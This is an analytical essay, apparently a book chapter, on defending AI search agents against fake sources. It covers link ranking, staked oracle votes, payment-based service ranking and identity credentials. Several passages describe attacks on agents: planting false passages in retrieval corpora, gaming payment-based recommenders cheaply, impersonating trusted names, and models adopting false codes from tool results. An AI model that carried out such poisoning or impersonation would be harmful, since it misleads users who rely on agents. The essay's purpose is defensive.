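Links between websites may be harder to get than social network friendships, because accepting a friend request takes one click and adding a link takes some editing. But attackers can get links in several ways without persuading an editor.

### Bought, hacked and inherited links

An attacker can pay for links. Under the formula with seeds, a link from a page with score *r* and *L* links adds *dr*/((1 − *d*)*L*) to the cluster's total. The link from a page with a score of 0.0002 and ten links would therefore add about 0.00011. The division by *L* provides some protection, because a page that sells a thousand links passes only a thousandth of its score along each. This suits the observation by Gyöngyi and colleagues that people tend to take less care over each link when a page has many. A search engine that catches a site selling links can also ignore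 all of its links, though it then loses the honest ones. (Payments can themselves serve as endorsements, since they cost the payer something.)

An attacker who hacks a trusted site doesn't have to buy links from it. How much the hack helps depends largely on whether the system scores whole sites or single pages. Gyöngyi and colleagues scored sites to save computing time, which would give a scam PDF planted on a university's site the university's full score. If the system scores pages, a file that nobody links to receives no score from the seeds, while the university's genuine pages receive some through the site's menus. An attacker with enough access could add a link to the scam file, but the site's administrators would be more likely to notice it. Open message boards are harder to protect because anyone can post a link on them without breaking in.

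When a domain's registration lapses, somebody else can also buy the name and receive the score from every old link. A system can reset a site's score when the registration date changes or the content suddenly becomes unrelated to what was there before. However, the date may not change if a buyer takes over the name before the old registration ends, and an honest organization that redesigns its site could lose its score by mistake. Choosing seeds backed by established organizations, as Gyöngyi and colleagues did, reduces the risk only for the seeds.

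### Citations that express no agreement

An honest site may also link to a fake to criticize it. A newspaper article about fake local news sites might link to all of them, and PageRank would count each link in their favor. Publishers can mark a link to tell search engines that it is not an endorsement, but many never do. A language model could read the sentence around each link and judge whether the writer approves of the page. This would catch many of these cases, and the attacker would have little control over the result because the honest publisher wrote the sentence.

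*AuthRank* (Jia, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025), formerly RAGRank, avoids the problem by replacing links with estimated agreement. It is designed for reports on cyberattacks, which seldom cite one another. A language model compares pairs of similar documents and scores from 0 to 1 how closely the later one continues the earlier one. This score becomes the strength of a link from the later document to the earlier one. The software runs PageRank on these links, lowers the scores of old documents, and adds credit for authors whose previous documents scored well.

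For each question, the system finds the passages most similar to it, twice as many as it needs, and keeps the half with the highest scores. It also shows the scores to the language model and instructs it to prefer passages with high scores. On a standard set of questions, with one to five false documents planted for each, this improved accuracy by about 10–15%.

Jia and colleagues also tried five questions about hacking groups, with ten false passages planted for each. The model answered four correctly. For instance, it identified Cozy Bear as Russian, relying on a Wikipedia article with a score of 0.92, despite planted passages with scores up to 0.31 describing the group as Chinese. For the fifth question, the search returned only false passages, all with low scores, and the model declined to answer, as an agent should in a data void.

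In another test, a planted blog post described an attacker's web domain as harmless. The model repeated this claim when it didn't have the scores, but said it did not know when it had them. It would probably have given the same answer if an honest post had correctly described a new domain as harmless. Jia and colleagues did not measure how often their method suppresses true reports, which matters in a field where the most urgent news often comes from a single source.

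The tests also assumed that the attacker did not know about the scores. An attacker who did could write fake documents that continue one another, since the method counts agreement as endorsement. RAGRank's restarts also go to all documents equally, so the fakes receive a *k*/*N* share of them. Restarting only from a vetted set of documents would remove that share, but honest documents could still endorse false ones by accident. Jia and colleagues saw their software make such links, largely because the false documents also contained correct statements. They also note that an attacker could build up authority by publishing accurate reports for a long time before publishing a false one.

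They decided against letting documents lower one another's scores. Negative links could record disagreement, but an attacker could also use them to push down legitimate sources.

### Popularity and truth

Even a sincere link from an honest site may be weak evidence that the linked page is accurate. In Gyöngyi and colleagues' sample, 13 advertising sites had high PageRank scores only because other sites linked to them automatically, and many links to web-hosting companies were standard notices naming the host. TrustRank was not meant to demote these sites, because they were not spam. It was designed to separate reputable sites from deceptive ones, and reputable sites can still publish inaccurate information.

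EigenTrust suffers less from this because its ratings record the result of a download. But it also assumes that participants who supply good files give honest ratings, and the spies exploited that assumption. On the web, being a good source is an even weaker sign of giving reliable endorsements. For example, a university may link to a backup program because it offers a student discount, even if no one there has tested whether the program can restore a lost file.

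Scoring sources separately for each topic reduces the problem, since a link from a site that specializes in data storage probably reflects more knowledge of backup software than a link from a sports club. An agent could also give more weight to links whose surrounding text reports a test or a purchase. Both methods still measure what other people think of a source, so a source that repeats a false belief shared by many honest experts will score well. The agent can use these scores to keep unknown sites from outweighing established ones, but it needs other evidence to decide between two established sites that disagree.

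## Weighting sources by money at risk

Endorsement-based methods score an honest website close to zero until somebody links to it. A deposit could give the site weight on its first day. The owner puts money at stake, and agents weight the site's claims in proportion to the amount.

Douceur showed that strangers cannot reliably prove that they are separate parties. This is a strong reason to weight sources by the money they have at risk instead of counting them.

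The deposit can also make lying unprofitable. Suppose a false claim earns its publisher *G*, and the publisher loses a deposit *D* with probability *q*. Lying is then profitable only if *G* is greater than *qD*. If a fake review of backup program B earns $20,000 in sales commissions, and publishers lose the deposit for half of such lies, a deposit above $40,000 removes the profit. If they lose it for only one lie in a hundred, the deposit has to exceed $2 million.

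### Splitting a stake

If weight is proportional to stake, 100 units have a weight of 100 whether one identity holds them all or 100 identities hold one each. But if weight grows with the square root of stake, a rule a designer might choose to limit the power of the rich, splitting a stake increases its total weight. If an attacker splits a stake of *s* equally among *k* identities, each has a weight of √(*s*/*k*), and together they have a weight of *k* × √(*s*/*k*) = √(*ks*), compared with √*s* for the unsplit stake.

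| How the attacker holds 100 units | Proportional weight | Square-root weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 identity with 100 | 100 | 10 |
| 4 identities with 25 each | 100 | 20 |
| 25 identities with 4 each | 100 | 50 |
| 100 identities with 1 each | 100 | 100 |

A cap on the weight of each identity also rewards splitting stake across identities. Rules under which weight grows faster than stake reward pooling instead. If weight is the square of stake, two parties with 10 units each have a total weight of 200 if they stake separately and 400 if they pool. To make the total immune to both splitting and pooling, the weight of *a* + *b* must always equal the weight of *a* plus the weight of *b*. If weights can't be negative, only proportional rules satisfy this. A system could use square roots safely if it also checked that each person had only one identity.

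When votes are proportional to stake, splitting a stake across a hundred accounts adds no votes, but it can still mislead an onlooker because the accounts look like a hundred parties that agree. An agent should therefore look at the share of stake behind an answer and ignore the number of accounts.

### How a staked vote settles a question

Somebody has to decide whether a depositor lied, and prediction markets have a lot of experience with this problem. On Polymarket, traders buy shares in the possible answers to a question. Shares in the winning answer pay out, and the others become worthless. Polymarket relies on UMA to determine the winning answer. UMA is a system in which holders of a digital token, also called UMA, vote on disputed facts.

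A participant proposes an answer and posts a bond, typically $750. According to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), others then have between two hours and two days to challenge the answer. If nobody does, it stands. A challenger has to post an equal bond. The first challenge usually resets the question so that someone can propose an answer again, and a further challenge sends it to a vote.

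Voters stake their tokens, submit hidden votes and reveal them later, so nobody can copy the others. The vote takes two to four days, and an answer needs 65% to pass. Voters on the losing side lose part of their stake, and stakers who don't vote also pay a penalty. Augur, an older system, works similarly. When someone challenges a result, token holders stake tokens on competing answers.

UMA has no independent body to hear appeals against its votes. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding one. After a market settles, the winning voters' stake would stay locked for a while, and anyone could post a bond to have trusted reviewers check the result. The reviewers could not reverse the payouts, but they could take the stake of anyone who voted for a false answer and use it to compensate traders.

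Most questions never reach a vote. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 1,604 disputes for 159,447 proposed answers on Polymarket, a rate of about 1%. Many disputes are also routine. Of the 3,323 UMA votes that Liu and colleagues collected, 54% ended with the verdict that it was too early to answer.

### What control of the vote has to cost

A staked vote is safe against a self-interested attacker only if controlling it costs more than a false result would earn. Liu and colleagues express this as a minimum stake. If an attacker needs a share *α* of the committed stake to control the vote, and a false result is worth *π*, voters must commit at least *π*/*α* in total. For example, if *α* is 65% and a false result is worth $650,000, voters must commit at least $1 million.

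A stake can safely back only a limited number of questions at once. If that $1 million backs two such questions, an attacker who holds $650,000 of it can falsify both and gain $1.3 million, but can lose at most $650,000.

Liu and colleagues compared the money bet on 3,029 challenged Polymarket markets with the UMA stake available at the time. In 24 of them, an attacker could have earned more from a false result than the stake needed to control the vote, even if every voter had taken part. This is under 1% of the markets, but an attacker can choose which ones to target.

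UMA's protection is weaker than this comparison implies, because it penalizes whoever loses the vote. An attacker who wins keeps the whole stake, while honest voters pay the penalty. The attacker's risk is that the token will lose value if people stop trusting the system. The survey *SoK: Market Microstructure for Decentralized Prediction Markets* (2025) points out that this would also make the next attack cheaper.

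Large holders already have much of the voting power they would otherwise have to buy to control a result. When the survey appeared, five wallets held 45.6% of the votes and 13 held more than 65%, enough to pass any result. Many voters also bet on the markets they judge. According to a *Wall Street Journal* analysis summarized by Webull, at least one voter had bet on the outcome in nearly a fifth of disputes. These bets give voters a motive to vote dishonestly that the penalties may not outweigh, though they don't prove that anyone did.

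### A bribe that costs nothing if it works

These systems rely on each voter choosing the truth because they expect the other voters to choose it too. Voters who cannot coordinate need an answer that each can find alone, and the truth is the obvious one. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a way to break this expectation, devised by Andrew Miller.

Suppose each voter earns a reward *P* of $10 for siding with the majority and nothing otherwise. An attacker promises $11 (*P* + *ε*) to everyone who votes for a lie, payable only if the truth wins.

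| What most others vote for | You vote for the truth | You vote for the lie, without the bribe | You vote for the lie, with the bribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | $10 | $0 | $11 |
| The lie | $0 | $10 | $10 |

The bribe makes voting for the lie pay more, whatever the other voters do. Voters do not have to believe that the attack will succeed, because the attacker has promised to compensate them if it fails. If they all follow their own interest, the lie wins and the attacker owes them nothing.

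Voters do have to believe that the attacker would pay. With 1,001 voters, the attacker would owe at most $5,500, which is $11 for each of 500 voters if the lie loses by one vote. The attacker can lock this sum in a blockchain program that pays out automatically. Soóki-Tóth et al. (2025) study bribery contracts of this kind, aimed at the participants who keep a cryptocurrency's records, and note that software can often verify whether a bribed participant did as asked. Hiding the ballots helps little if voters reveal them afterwards.

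Large deposits raise the sum the attacker must set aside, though the attacker still pays nothing if the attack works. If voters in the minority also lose a $1,000 deposit, the bribe has to exceed $1,010, and the attacker needs about $505,000 instead of $5,500.

Buterin also considered letting each round of voting decide who earns the rewards from the round before, so that an attacker would have to corrupt every later round too. But if voters expected an attacker to buy one distant round, they would have a reason to cooperate with the attacker in all the earlier ones. As another defense, just over half the voters could back the truth while the rest collected the bribe. This fails because each voter assigned to the truth would earn more by switching.

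The argument assumes that voters care only about their own payoff. Buterin observed that Bitcoin-style mining has the same weakness and has survived, perhaps because enough participants are honest. Concentrated ownership may help, because a holder with 10% of the tokens bears 10% of the loss if a scandal drives down their price, while a small holder can take the bribe and barely affect the price.

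### The Ukraine minerals vote of March 2025

In March 2025, Polymarket traders traded about $7 million in a market on whether Ukraine and the United States would strike a minerals deal before April. Someone proposed the answer "Yes" before the two countries had reached a qualifying agreement. Another participant challenged it, and the question went to UMA's voters, who could have ruled that it was too early. They chose "Yes" while there was still no agreement, and the market paid the traders who had bet on one.

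ForkLog, relaying a post by the journalist Colin Wu, reported that one large holder had cast 5 million tokens, a quarter of the votes, through three accounts. CoinDesk's *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack* (2025) identified a wallet called BornTooLate.eth, which held over 1.3 million tokens and had voted "Yes". A holding that size would have cost more than $2 million.

Profit doesn't explain the result well. CoinDesk found that the largest winner made just over $55,000, and that BornTooLate.eth had started collecting tokens more than a year earlier. A quarter of the votes was also far short of 65%, so many other voters must have backed "Yes".

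They may have been afraid of losing money. *Governance Attack Strikes Polymarket* repeats the account of a user of the social network X, who blamed negligence. According to this user, Polymarket announced that the market was not ready to resolve only after the voters had submitted their hidden votes, and large holders then revealed "Yes" votes to avoid a penalty. The evidence for this account is thin, but it fits the incentives, because a voter who expects the majority to be wrong can expect to lose money by voting correctly.

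The vote probably met the safety condition. If 5 million tokens were a quarter of the total, about 20 million were cast. At the price implied by CoinDesk's estimate, 65% of those were worth around $20 million, nearly three times the market's entire trading volume. Buying control of the vote would probably have cost more than an attacker could win, but the result was still false. Polymarket refused refunds, saying this was not a "market failure".

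More recent cases also show how closely voters and traders watch large holders. Barron's (2026) describes a market on whether Presidents Trump and Xi had spoken. The odds of "Yes" rose as high as 96.5%, without any fresh news, after a voter with roughly 10% of the votes announced a "Yes" vote on Discord, a chat service. In June 2026, a market worth over $120 million depended on whether an agreement between the United States and Iran counted as a permanent peace deal. Critics called the agreement an interim measure, but 99% of the voting power backed "Yes", according to The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal market* (2026). When a system pays voters to agree, a near-unanimous vote is weak corroboration, so an agent should count the result as one source.

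### Payments as endorsements

A payment can also serve as an endorsement. *Sybil-Resistant Service Discovery for Agent Economies* (Shi and Joo, 2025) proposes TraceRank, which ranks online services by the reputation of the agents and people who pay for them. TraceRank uses payments made through x402, a standard that lets software pay for a web service as part of an ordinary request and records the payment publicly.

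Each address starts with a seed score based on outside evidence, such as a trading record or standing on a social network, and an unknown address starts at zero. A service's score is its seed score plus a fraction of its payers' average score, weighted toward larger and more recent payments. Shi and Joo compare a spam service that receives 10,000 payments of $1 from new wallets with a good service that receives 50 payments of $100 from established traders. The spam service has more payments and revenue, but its payers have no reputation, so they add nothing to its score.

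An attacker can pay itself and lose only a small fee. TraceRank handles the simplest case, since payments from new wallets add nothing, but an attacker with a single reputable wallet can still succeed. Because the formula takes an average, a fake service with one reputable payer scores as well as a real service with fifty payers of the same standing. TraceRank also doesn't divide a payer's score among the services it pays, as PageRank divides a page's score among its links, so the same wallet could raise the scores of a thousand fake services equally.

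TraceRank's weighting also rewards splitting a payment into smaller ones. A payment of *v* dollars gets a weight of ln(1 + *v*), which is meant to limit the influence of big spenders. A hundred payments of $1 therefore get a total weight of 69, compared with 4.6 for a single payment of $100.

An attacker could use this to damage a competitor. The good service's 50 payments have a combined weight of about 231. If the attacker sent it 333 payments of $1 from new wallets, those payments would have the same combined weight and would halve the average reputation of its payers. The victim would keep the $333. Shi and Joo had not yet tested TraceRank in experiments.

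*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used 66 million x402 payments, worth $6.1 million, to calculate the cost of getting a fake service to the top of the recommendations for 813 real buyers. One simple method ranks services by how much they receive from a buyer's co-users, who are others that pay the same providers as the buyer. An attacker could become a co-user by making a tiny payment to one of those providers, then make a huge payment to itself, which it gets back. This put the fake service at the top for about two cents. Ranking services by how many co-users pay them, instead of how much those co-users spend, raised the cost to $358.

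Anduin caps the weight of an endorsement at the amount the endorser has paid to providers the buyer already uses. If a fake customer pays $5 to such a provider and $1,000 to the attacker's own service, the service can gain a rating of at most 5. Ramji and colleagues proved that the rating can never exceed the attacker's total payments to these honest providers, however many fake customers the attacker creates. In the most accurate version of Anduin, reaching the top position for all 813 buyers cost $8,259, a fifth of those buyers' total spending.

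This protection reduced accuracy only slightly. Anduin's top recommendation was the next new provider the buyer paid in 22.8% of cases, compared with 23.2% for counting co-users. But buyers can choose a poor service, so the test measures popularity more than quality.

The proof also holds only if no honest customer has paid the fake service, and an attacker could break that condition by running a useful service for a while. Although capturing all the buyers was expensive, capturing only the largest cost $291, about 2% of what that buyer had spent. A new service without co-users gets no rating, so the method brings back the problem for newcomers that deposits were supposed to solve.

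Negative ratings must cost money too, or attackers will use them against honest services. In *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026), a buyer's complaint reduces how much business others will route through a provider. A malicious buyer must first pay honest providers to gain any influence over them, and the damage cannot exceed a fixed multiple of those payments. If trust can pass through at most four links, $100 in payments can destroy no more than $300 of trust between honest participants. By contrast, ratings under ERC-8004, a standard for registering AI agents, require no stake.

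### Bonds behind published claims

UMA's $750 bond already backs a single statement, and a web publisher could post a similar bond. For example, a site that lists an airline's customer-service number could post one, and an agent could give the number weight only while no one had successfully challenged it. The airline, or anyone else who knew the number was false, could challenge it by posting a matching bond and win part of the publisher's money.

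If a challenger receives half of a $750 bond for winning and loses $750 for losing, they can expect to profit only if their chance of winning is above two-thirds. The airline can easily prove which numbers are its own, but a reader who suspects that a review of a backup program is biased has much less chance of proving it and would probably stay silent.

The size of the bond should depend on how much a lie could earn. The $4,500 that the call center took from Marcia Hannon alone would have paid for six $750 bonds. A single bond for a whole site has the same weakness as a stake that backs several votes, because a publisher who tells a hundred lies loses it only once.

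Bonds would cost honest publishers money too. A claim that a backup program is reliable may take two years to test, and the bond would stay locked until then. At 5% interest, locking up $1,000 for two years costs a publisher about $100. A large software company would hardly notice, but a volunteer who posted a bond that size for each of 50 programs would lose about $5,000.

### Rich sources and unjudged claims

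The most basic objection to stake-weighting is that it favors wealthy sources whether or not they are accurate. Suppose two independent reviewers stake $1,000 each on program A, and the company behind program B stakes $50,000 on its own product. B gets 96% of the weight. Requiring a fixed deposit of $1,000 per page wouldn't change this, because the company could publish 50 pages. A contributor to *Evidence-Based Subjective Logic and Sybil-resistance*, a discussion among Ethereum researchers, wrote that a reputation system in which reputation is easy to buy is "functionally a plutocratic social consensus algorithm".

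If the judge knows the facts, liars lose their stakes and weight gradually moves to accurate sources. But when the judge is a majority of stakeholders, weight moves to whoever predicts the majority best, and a rich source can be part of that majority.

A better reply is to treat the deposit as a prize for proving the claim false, and give it no weight as a vote. The company's $50,000 would then give people a reason to test program B. However, the reviewers could not afford to challenge the company if they had to match its deposit. If challenges were nearly free, the company could file many frivolous challenges against its critics.

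The other major objection is that nobody will ever rule on most claims on the web. UMA's record is somewhat reassuring, since about 99% of proposed answers stand without a dispute, and the threat of a challenge may be enough to keep proposers honest. But Polymarket traders have a reason to check those answers because they lose money when one is false, and hardly anyone has a comparable reason to check whether program B restores files.

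Random checks could replace motivated challengers. Liu and colleagues cite benchmarks in which AI agents complete web-search tasks for up to about $0.20 each. At that price, checking 5% of a thousand claims would cost up to about $10. If every check of a false claim caught the lie, a deposit would need to be 20 times what the lie could earn, so a lie worth $500 would require a deposit of $10,000.

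An agent that checks a claim by searching the web may find the same fake pages that supported the claim. Calling the phone number or restoring a file with the program would give much better evidence, though it would cost more than $0.20.

Many claims also have no definite answer. Liu and colleagues exclude ambiguous questions from their guarantees, because a system can't fairly punish voters for a wrong answer when no single answer is right. The Iran market had this problem despite its written rules. A web page's claim that program B is "the best choice for a small office" has no rules for judging it, so a publisher could stake any amount on it at almost no risk.

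## Weighting sources by verified identity

Verified identity gives each party a single weight regardless of its wealth or how many pages it publishes, whereas a stake gives the most weight to whoever can pay the most. It also has strong theoretical support, since Douceur's result implies that under realistic conditions only an authority that vouches for identities can remove the Sybil problem completely.

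In the earlier example, the agent could give the three fake review sites for backup program B a single shared weight only if it knew that one company ran them all. An authority that linked every site to its owner would provide that information.

An authority can check several different facts about a source, and passing one check says little about the others.

| What the authority checks | Kind of system | What the check leaves open |
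|---|---|---|
| Control of a domain | Domain certificates | Who the owner is, and how many other domains they have |
| Legal identity of a publisher | Publisher audits | Whether a particular article is true |
| Uniqueness of a person | Proof of personhood | What the person knows, and who may be paying them |
| Origin of a file | Content credentials | Whether the file gives a true picture of events |

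### Domain certificates and content credentials

When an agent opens a website over an encrypted connection, the site presents a certificate that links its domain name to a cryptographic key. A certificate authority, an organization that browser makers trust to issue certificates, signs it after checking that the applicant controls the domain, for example by asking them to put a random code at a particular address on the site. According to Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) in *Personhood credentials*, this system lets users trust that they have reached the correct website.

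Software can get a certificate for a domain in seconds, often for free, so an attacker can get certificates for a hundred domains as easily as for one. A certificate by itself therefore does little against Sybil identities. It is useful when the agent already knows which domain to trust. For example, if the agent has a list of airlines' official domains, a certificate confirms that a page with a phone number came from one of them.

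Content credentials do a similar job for single files. They follow a standard called C2PA, after the industry coalition that wrote it. A camera or editing program computes a hash of the file, adds a record of how it made or changed the file, and signs both. If someone later alters the file, the hash no longer matches. Adler and colleagues mention Truepic, a smartphone app whose photos carry this kind of proof that nobody has tampered with them.

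Anyone can strip the credentials from a file, for instance by taking a screenshot. As long as most genuine files also lack credentials, an agent can't conclude much from their absence. A camera will also sign a photograph of a staged scene.

### Auditing a publisher

The press freedom organization Reporters Without Borders started a standard for news outlets called the Journalism Trust Initiative. According to the initiative's *FAQ*, an outlet first assesses itself against 130 criteria, such as ownership, funding and corrections, and can publish its answers as a transparency report. The outlet can then pay an outside firm for an audit. A certificate lasts two years, and the auditor has to check the outlet again during that time.

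By July 2026, more than 2,600 outlets in 135 countries were using the standard and over 900 had published transparency reports, according to the Journalism Trust Initiative. Far fewer seem to get certified. The initiative's *Two hundred and fifty media outlets across Latin America* counts 14 certified outlets among the 250 that had started within a year. In Ukraine, the initiative counted 12 among more than 100. An agent should look for the certificate itself, because an outlet can publish a transparency report whatever its answers are.

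An audit would be a serious obstacle for a site like the Kalamazoo Beacon, whose owners NPR could not identify. However, outlets choose and pay their auditors and can change firms at renewal, which gives the firms some reason to be lenient. Certification is also becoming more valuable, because the European Media Freedom Act requires large platforms to warn certified outlets before restricting their content and to offer them a fast appeal. These protections give honest outlets a reason to get certified, but propagandists who pass the audit would receive them too.

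The standard covers only news organizations, so it can't help an agent choose between two unknown sites that review backup software.

### One person, one credential

World ID, from the company Tools for Humanity, is the largest proof-of-personhood system. To join, a person looks into an Orb, a device that photographs the eyes and face. The company explains in Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* that the Orb confirms that a real human is in front of it and turns the images into an iris code, which shows whether the same person has registered before. It then encrypts the images and sends them to the person's phone.

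Fortune (2025) reported that about 13 million people had verified themselves with World ID by June 2025. By April 2026 the company behind it counted 17.9 million sign-ups, about 1.1 million of them in North America, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). The dating app Tinder was extending a trial of World ID from Japan to the United States. Total sign-ups still amounted to about one person in 450 worldwide, so an agent that ignored everyone without a World ID would ignore almost everyone.

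Adler and colleagues propose a broader class of systems, which they call personhood credentials. A government could issue one to each holder of a tax number, for example, without scanning anyone's eyes. They require that an issuer give each person at most one credential, and that nobody be able to link a person's activity on different services, even if the services and the issuer cooperate.

Cryptography can prevent a person from opening several accounts on one service while keeping their identity private. The credential holder's phone combines a stored secret with the service's name to produce a pseudonym. The same person always gets the same pseudonym on a given service, so they can't open a second account there, but their pseudonyms on two services look unrelated. The phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof that a valid credential backs the pseudonym, without revealing which one.

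This limits a person to one account per site, but a search agent reads many sites. If someone reviews program B on ten sites, the agent sees ten unrelated pseudonyms. The limit also applies separately to each issuer, so if the sites accept credentials from three issuers, one person can pass as 30 reviewers. Reviewers could instead derive their pseudonyms from the name of the product. The agent could then tell which reviews of program B used the same credential, and one person could pass as at most three reviewers.

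### How models react to familiar names

Language models already favor some sources by name, usually without checking that the name is genuine. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models from six providers. The study showed each model two news stories with the same content, attributed to different outlets, and asked which had the higher journalistic standards. It ran similar tests with research papers and online shops. Larger models generally had stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences tended to agree with each other.

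Some of this is sensible, because a journal's specialty is useful information. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the papers were about health, but 19% when they were about computer vision.

The preference can also outweigh an article's content. Khan and colleagues collected coverage of 3,855 events from AllSides, a site that shows articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets side by side. When they swapped the outlets' names, the models' choices shifted noticeably with the names. The models still chose right-leaning articles that appeared under the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Telling the models not to favor any source had little effect, and sometimes strengthened the preference.

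Newer models behave similarly in live searches. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) gave 12 agents requests for products, hotels and research papers, and worked out which websites each agent preferred or avoided when the items were equally suitable. They then compared pairs of items in which one met one requirement fewer than the other and the agent picked only one. The agents typically picked the worse item 68% of the time when it came from a preferred site and the better one came from an avoided site, 2% of the time when the sites were reversed, and 19% of the time when they had no clear preference between the sites.

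Sites can differ in ways other than their names, so Song and colleagues also showed the same items under swapped sources. In the shopping tests, an item was 19 to 65 percentage points more likely to be chosen under a preferred site's name than under an avoided one's. For most models, the web address accounted for over 80% of the effect of revealing the source, and names in the text added little. This may help explain why scammers find it so useful to plant files on a university's website.

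One likely cause is that a site's name often predicts quality. Song and colleagues trained three small models to choose between products from invented shops. When one shop had the better product in 80% of the training examples, the models later chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time when the products were equally good. They had learned to rely on the shop's name, a shortcut that works as long as the name is genuine.

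If an attacker can copy a trusted name, weighting sources by name makes an agent easier to fool than ignoring names would. Suppose an agent gives a well-known computer magazine a weight of 4 and unknown sites a weight of 1. Two unknown but honest sites recommend program A, and one fake page that uses the magazine's name recommends program B. B wins by 4 to 2. If the agent had weighted all three pages equally, A would have won by 2 to 1.

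Certificates stop an attacker from using the magazine's exact domain, but the attacker can register a similar one. Khan and colleagues warn that models treat similar-looking forms of a name alike, which makes impersonation easier. The models can also fail to recognize genuine accounts. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when it saw the full name, but only 53% when it saw the organization's real X handle, @apfactcheck.

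An agent's builder could have ordinary software compare each domain with a register of known publishers before the model reads the page. Telling the model that a claim is unverified may not be enough. In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 records that contained a false code. The model adopted the code in 14 of 24 trials when the record had no warning, and in 15 of 24 when a field marked the record as unchecked. In a separate run of 96 trials, the model had a tool for checking the code, used it every time, and never adopted a false code. The experiment tested one model on an artificial task, but it suggests that builders should give agents a way to check identities rather than rely on warning labels.

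### Sold and rented identities

*The economic security of Proof of Personhood services* suggests judging an identity system by how much an attacker must pay for each identity after the first. Ideally, the first identity would be free and more would be impossible to get at any price.

Phone verification is weak evidence of identity because it is cheap to buy. Many sites text a code to each new user, and sellers with large stocks of SIM cards receive these codes on behalf of customers. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced an index of daily prices for this service, covering more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. One verification costs about $0.08 for Facebook and $0.12 for Amazon, according to The Star's *How much does an army of bots cost?* (2025).

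Stricter rules raise the price. It averaged $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo identification, and $0.26 in the United States. But an attacker can buy phone numbers from a cheap country, unless the site or the agent treats numbers differently by country.

Accounts that have passed stronger checks are also for sale. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes online shops that advertise verified accounts at banks and payment companies. One shop sells Gmail accounts from about $1.37. It also offers accounts with university addresses, which would appeal to anyone trying to fool a model that favors academic sources.

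Iris scans have not prevented this trade. In 2023, Gizmodo relayed a report that people in China were buying the iris data of people in Cambodia, Kenya and other countries for as little as $30. The company behind World ID said people were selling verified IDs, not scans. The Block reported that the company had found people being paid to register an ID that then went to someone else's phone. The company changed the sign-up process and pointed out that people can reclaim an ID with a second scan. A buyer therefore risks losing the ID to the seller.

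Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024) studied Idena in *Compressed to 0*. Idena nearly met Douceur's condition that everyone take the test at once. Every one to three weeks, all participants had to solve six picture puzzles in the same two minutes, so hardly anyone could maintain more than one account alone. Idena also discouraged sales by locking a fifth of each account's earnings as a deposit. A seller who kept a copy of the key could withdraw the deposit after the sale, which destroyed the account. A buyer could avoid this risk by renting the account instead.

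Bots did not get past Idena's puzzles, but operators started paying real people to solve them and hand over control of their accounts. This was profitable even though the rewards were only about $2 to $14 per session. By May 2022, 23 operators controlled at least 40% of the accounts, and three of them controlled about 19%. If an agent had polled 100 random Idena accounts, around 40 of the answers would have come from those 23 operators.

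Nikulin helped found Idena, and both he and Berman hold its tokens. They had a financial reason to play these findings down, which makes the findings more credible.

An attacker might need to rent each identity only once, to post a single review. If each person charged $14, a thousand reviews would cost $14,000. This is over a hundred times the price of a thousand phone verifications, but still less than the $20,000 in commissions that the fake review of program B earned in the earlier example. AI models can probably solve Idena's puzzles by now, in which case the attacker would not need to pay people.

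### Shell companies and hijacked publishers

Companies are easier to multiply than people, because one person can legally own many. If the maker of program B sets up a separate company for each of its three review sites, all three can pass a properly conducted check of their legal identity, and the agent still counts them as three parties. At an assumed $500 per company, this costs the maker $1,500.

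The authority would have to find out who ultimately controls each company, which is hard when the owners use paid directors or register the company in a country that keeps ownership secret. The Journalism Trust Initiative asks outlets about ownership, and its auditors may notice evasive answers. Each audit also costs money, so an attacker with 50 shell companies would have to pay for 50 audits.

Attackers can also take over an identity someone else has earned. The scammers who planted PDF files on university websites did not need their own certificates, because a university's certificate covers every file on its domain. If a university signed its official documents with a key kept off the web server, a planted file would have no valid signature. But someone who stole an editor's login could publish through the normal process and have the file signed automatically, and attackers would have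 more reason to steal logins as agents gave more weight to verified publishers.

### Honest people who stay anonymous

Suppose an employee of the company that makes program B knows that the program often fails to restore files, and says so anonymously on a forum. An agent that counts only identified sources will ignore this warning but count the company's verified page.

Adler and colleagues acknowledge that people without credentials may have their contributions discounted or even labeled as disinformation. They cite estimates that 850 million people have no official identity document, and note that a hostile government could deny credentials to its critics.

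In discussing AI agents, they add an economic argument for why this problem gets worse. When honest parties can easily prove that they are trustworthy, others start to suspect anyone who doesn't, so a voluntary check becomes compulsory in practice. That suspicion is fair if honest people lose nothing by providing proof, but the employee could lose their job by doing so. A personhood credential would help a little, because it would show that the warning came from one real person without giving a name, but it would not show that the person worked for the company.

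People may also have good reasons to distrust the check itself. According to Fortune, authorities in Germany and Argentina had investigated World's technology over privacy, and Spain and Hong Kong had banned it. People can't change their irises after a leak the way they can change a password. Tools for Humanity says it stores no personal or biometric data and the verification information stays on the user's phone. EPIC, an American privacy group, objects to the payments, arguing that people in need are selling their biometric data. It quotes a bus terminal worker in Nairobi who had heard there was money to be made and said, "Right now life isn't easy."

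### Who checks the issuer

An identity system moves the agent's trust from many unknown sources to a few issuers, but the agent still needs a way to verify those issuers. Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues raise this problem in *Who Watches the Watchmen?*

A dishonest issuer could create credentials for people who do not exist. Adler and colleagues list this threat and recommend outside audits. The privacy protections make such fraud harder to detect, because pseudonyms for invented people look the same as pseudonyms for real people. An issuer can also refuse applicants or decide which services may use its credentials.

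If an agent accepts several issuers, no single one can shut a person out. But each additional issuer gives everyone, including attackers, another identity. An agent that accepts ten issuers is also only as safe as the most careless of them. The agent could limit the damage by capping the total weight of the sources that any one issuer has verified.

### Making a bad record last

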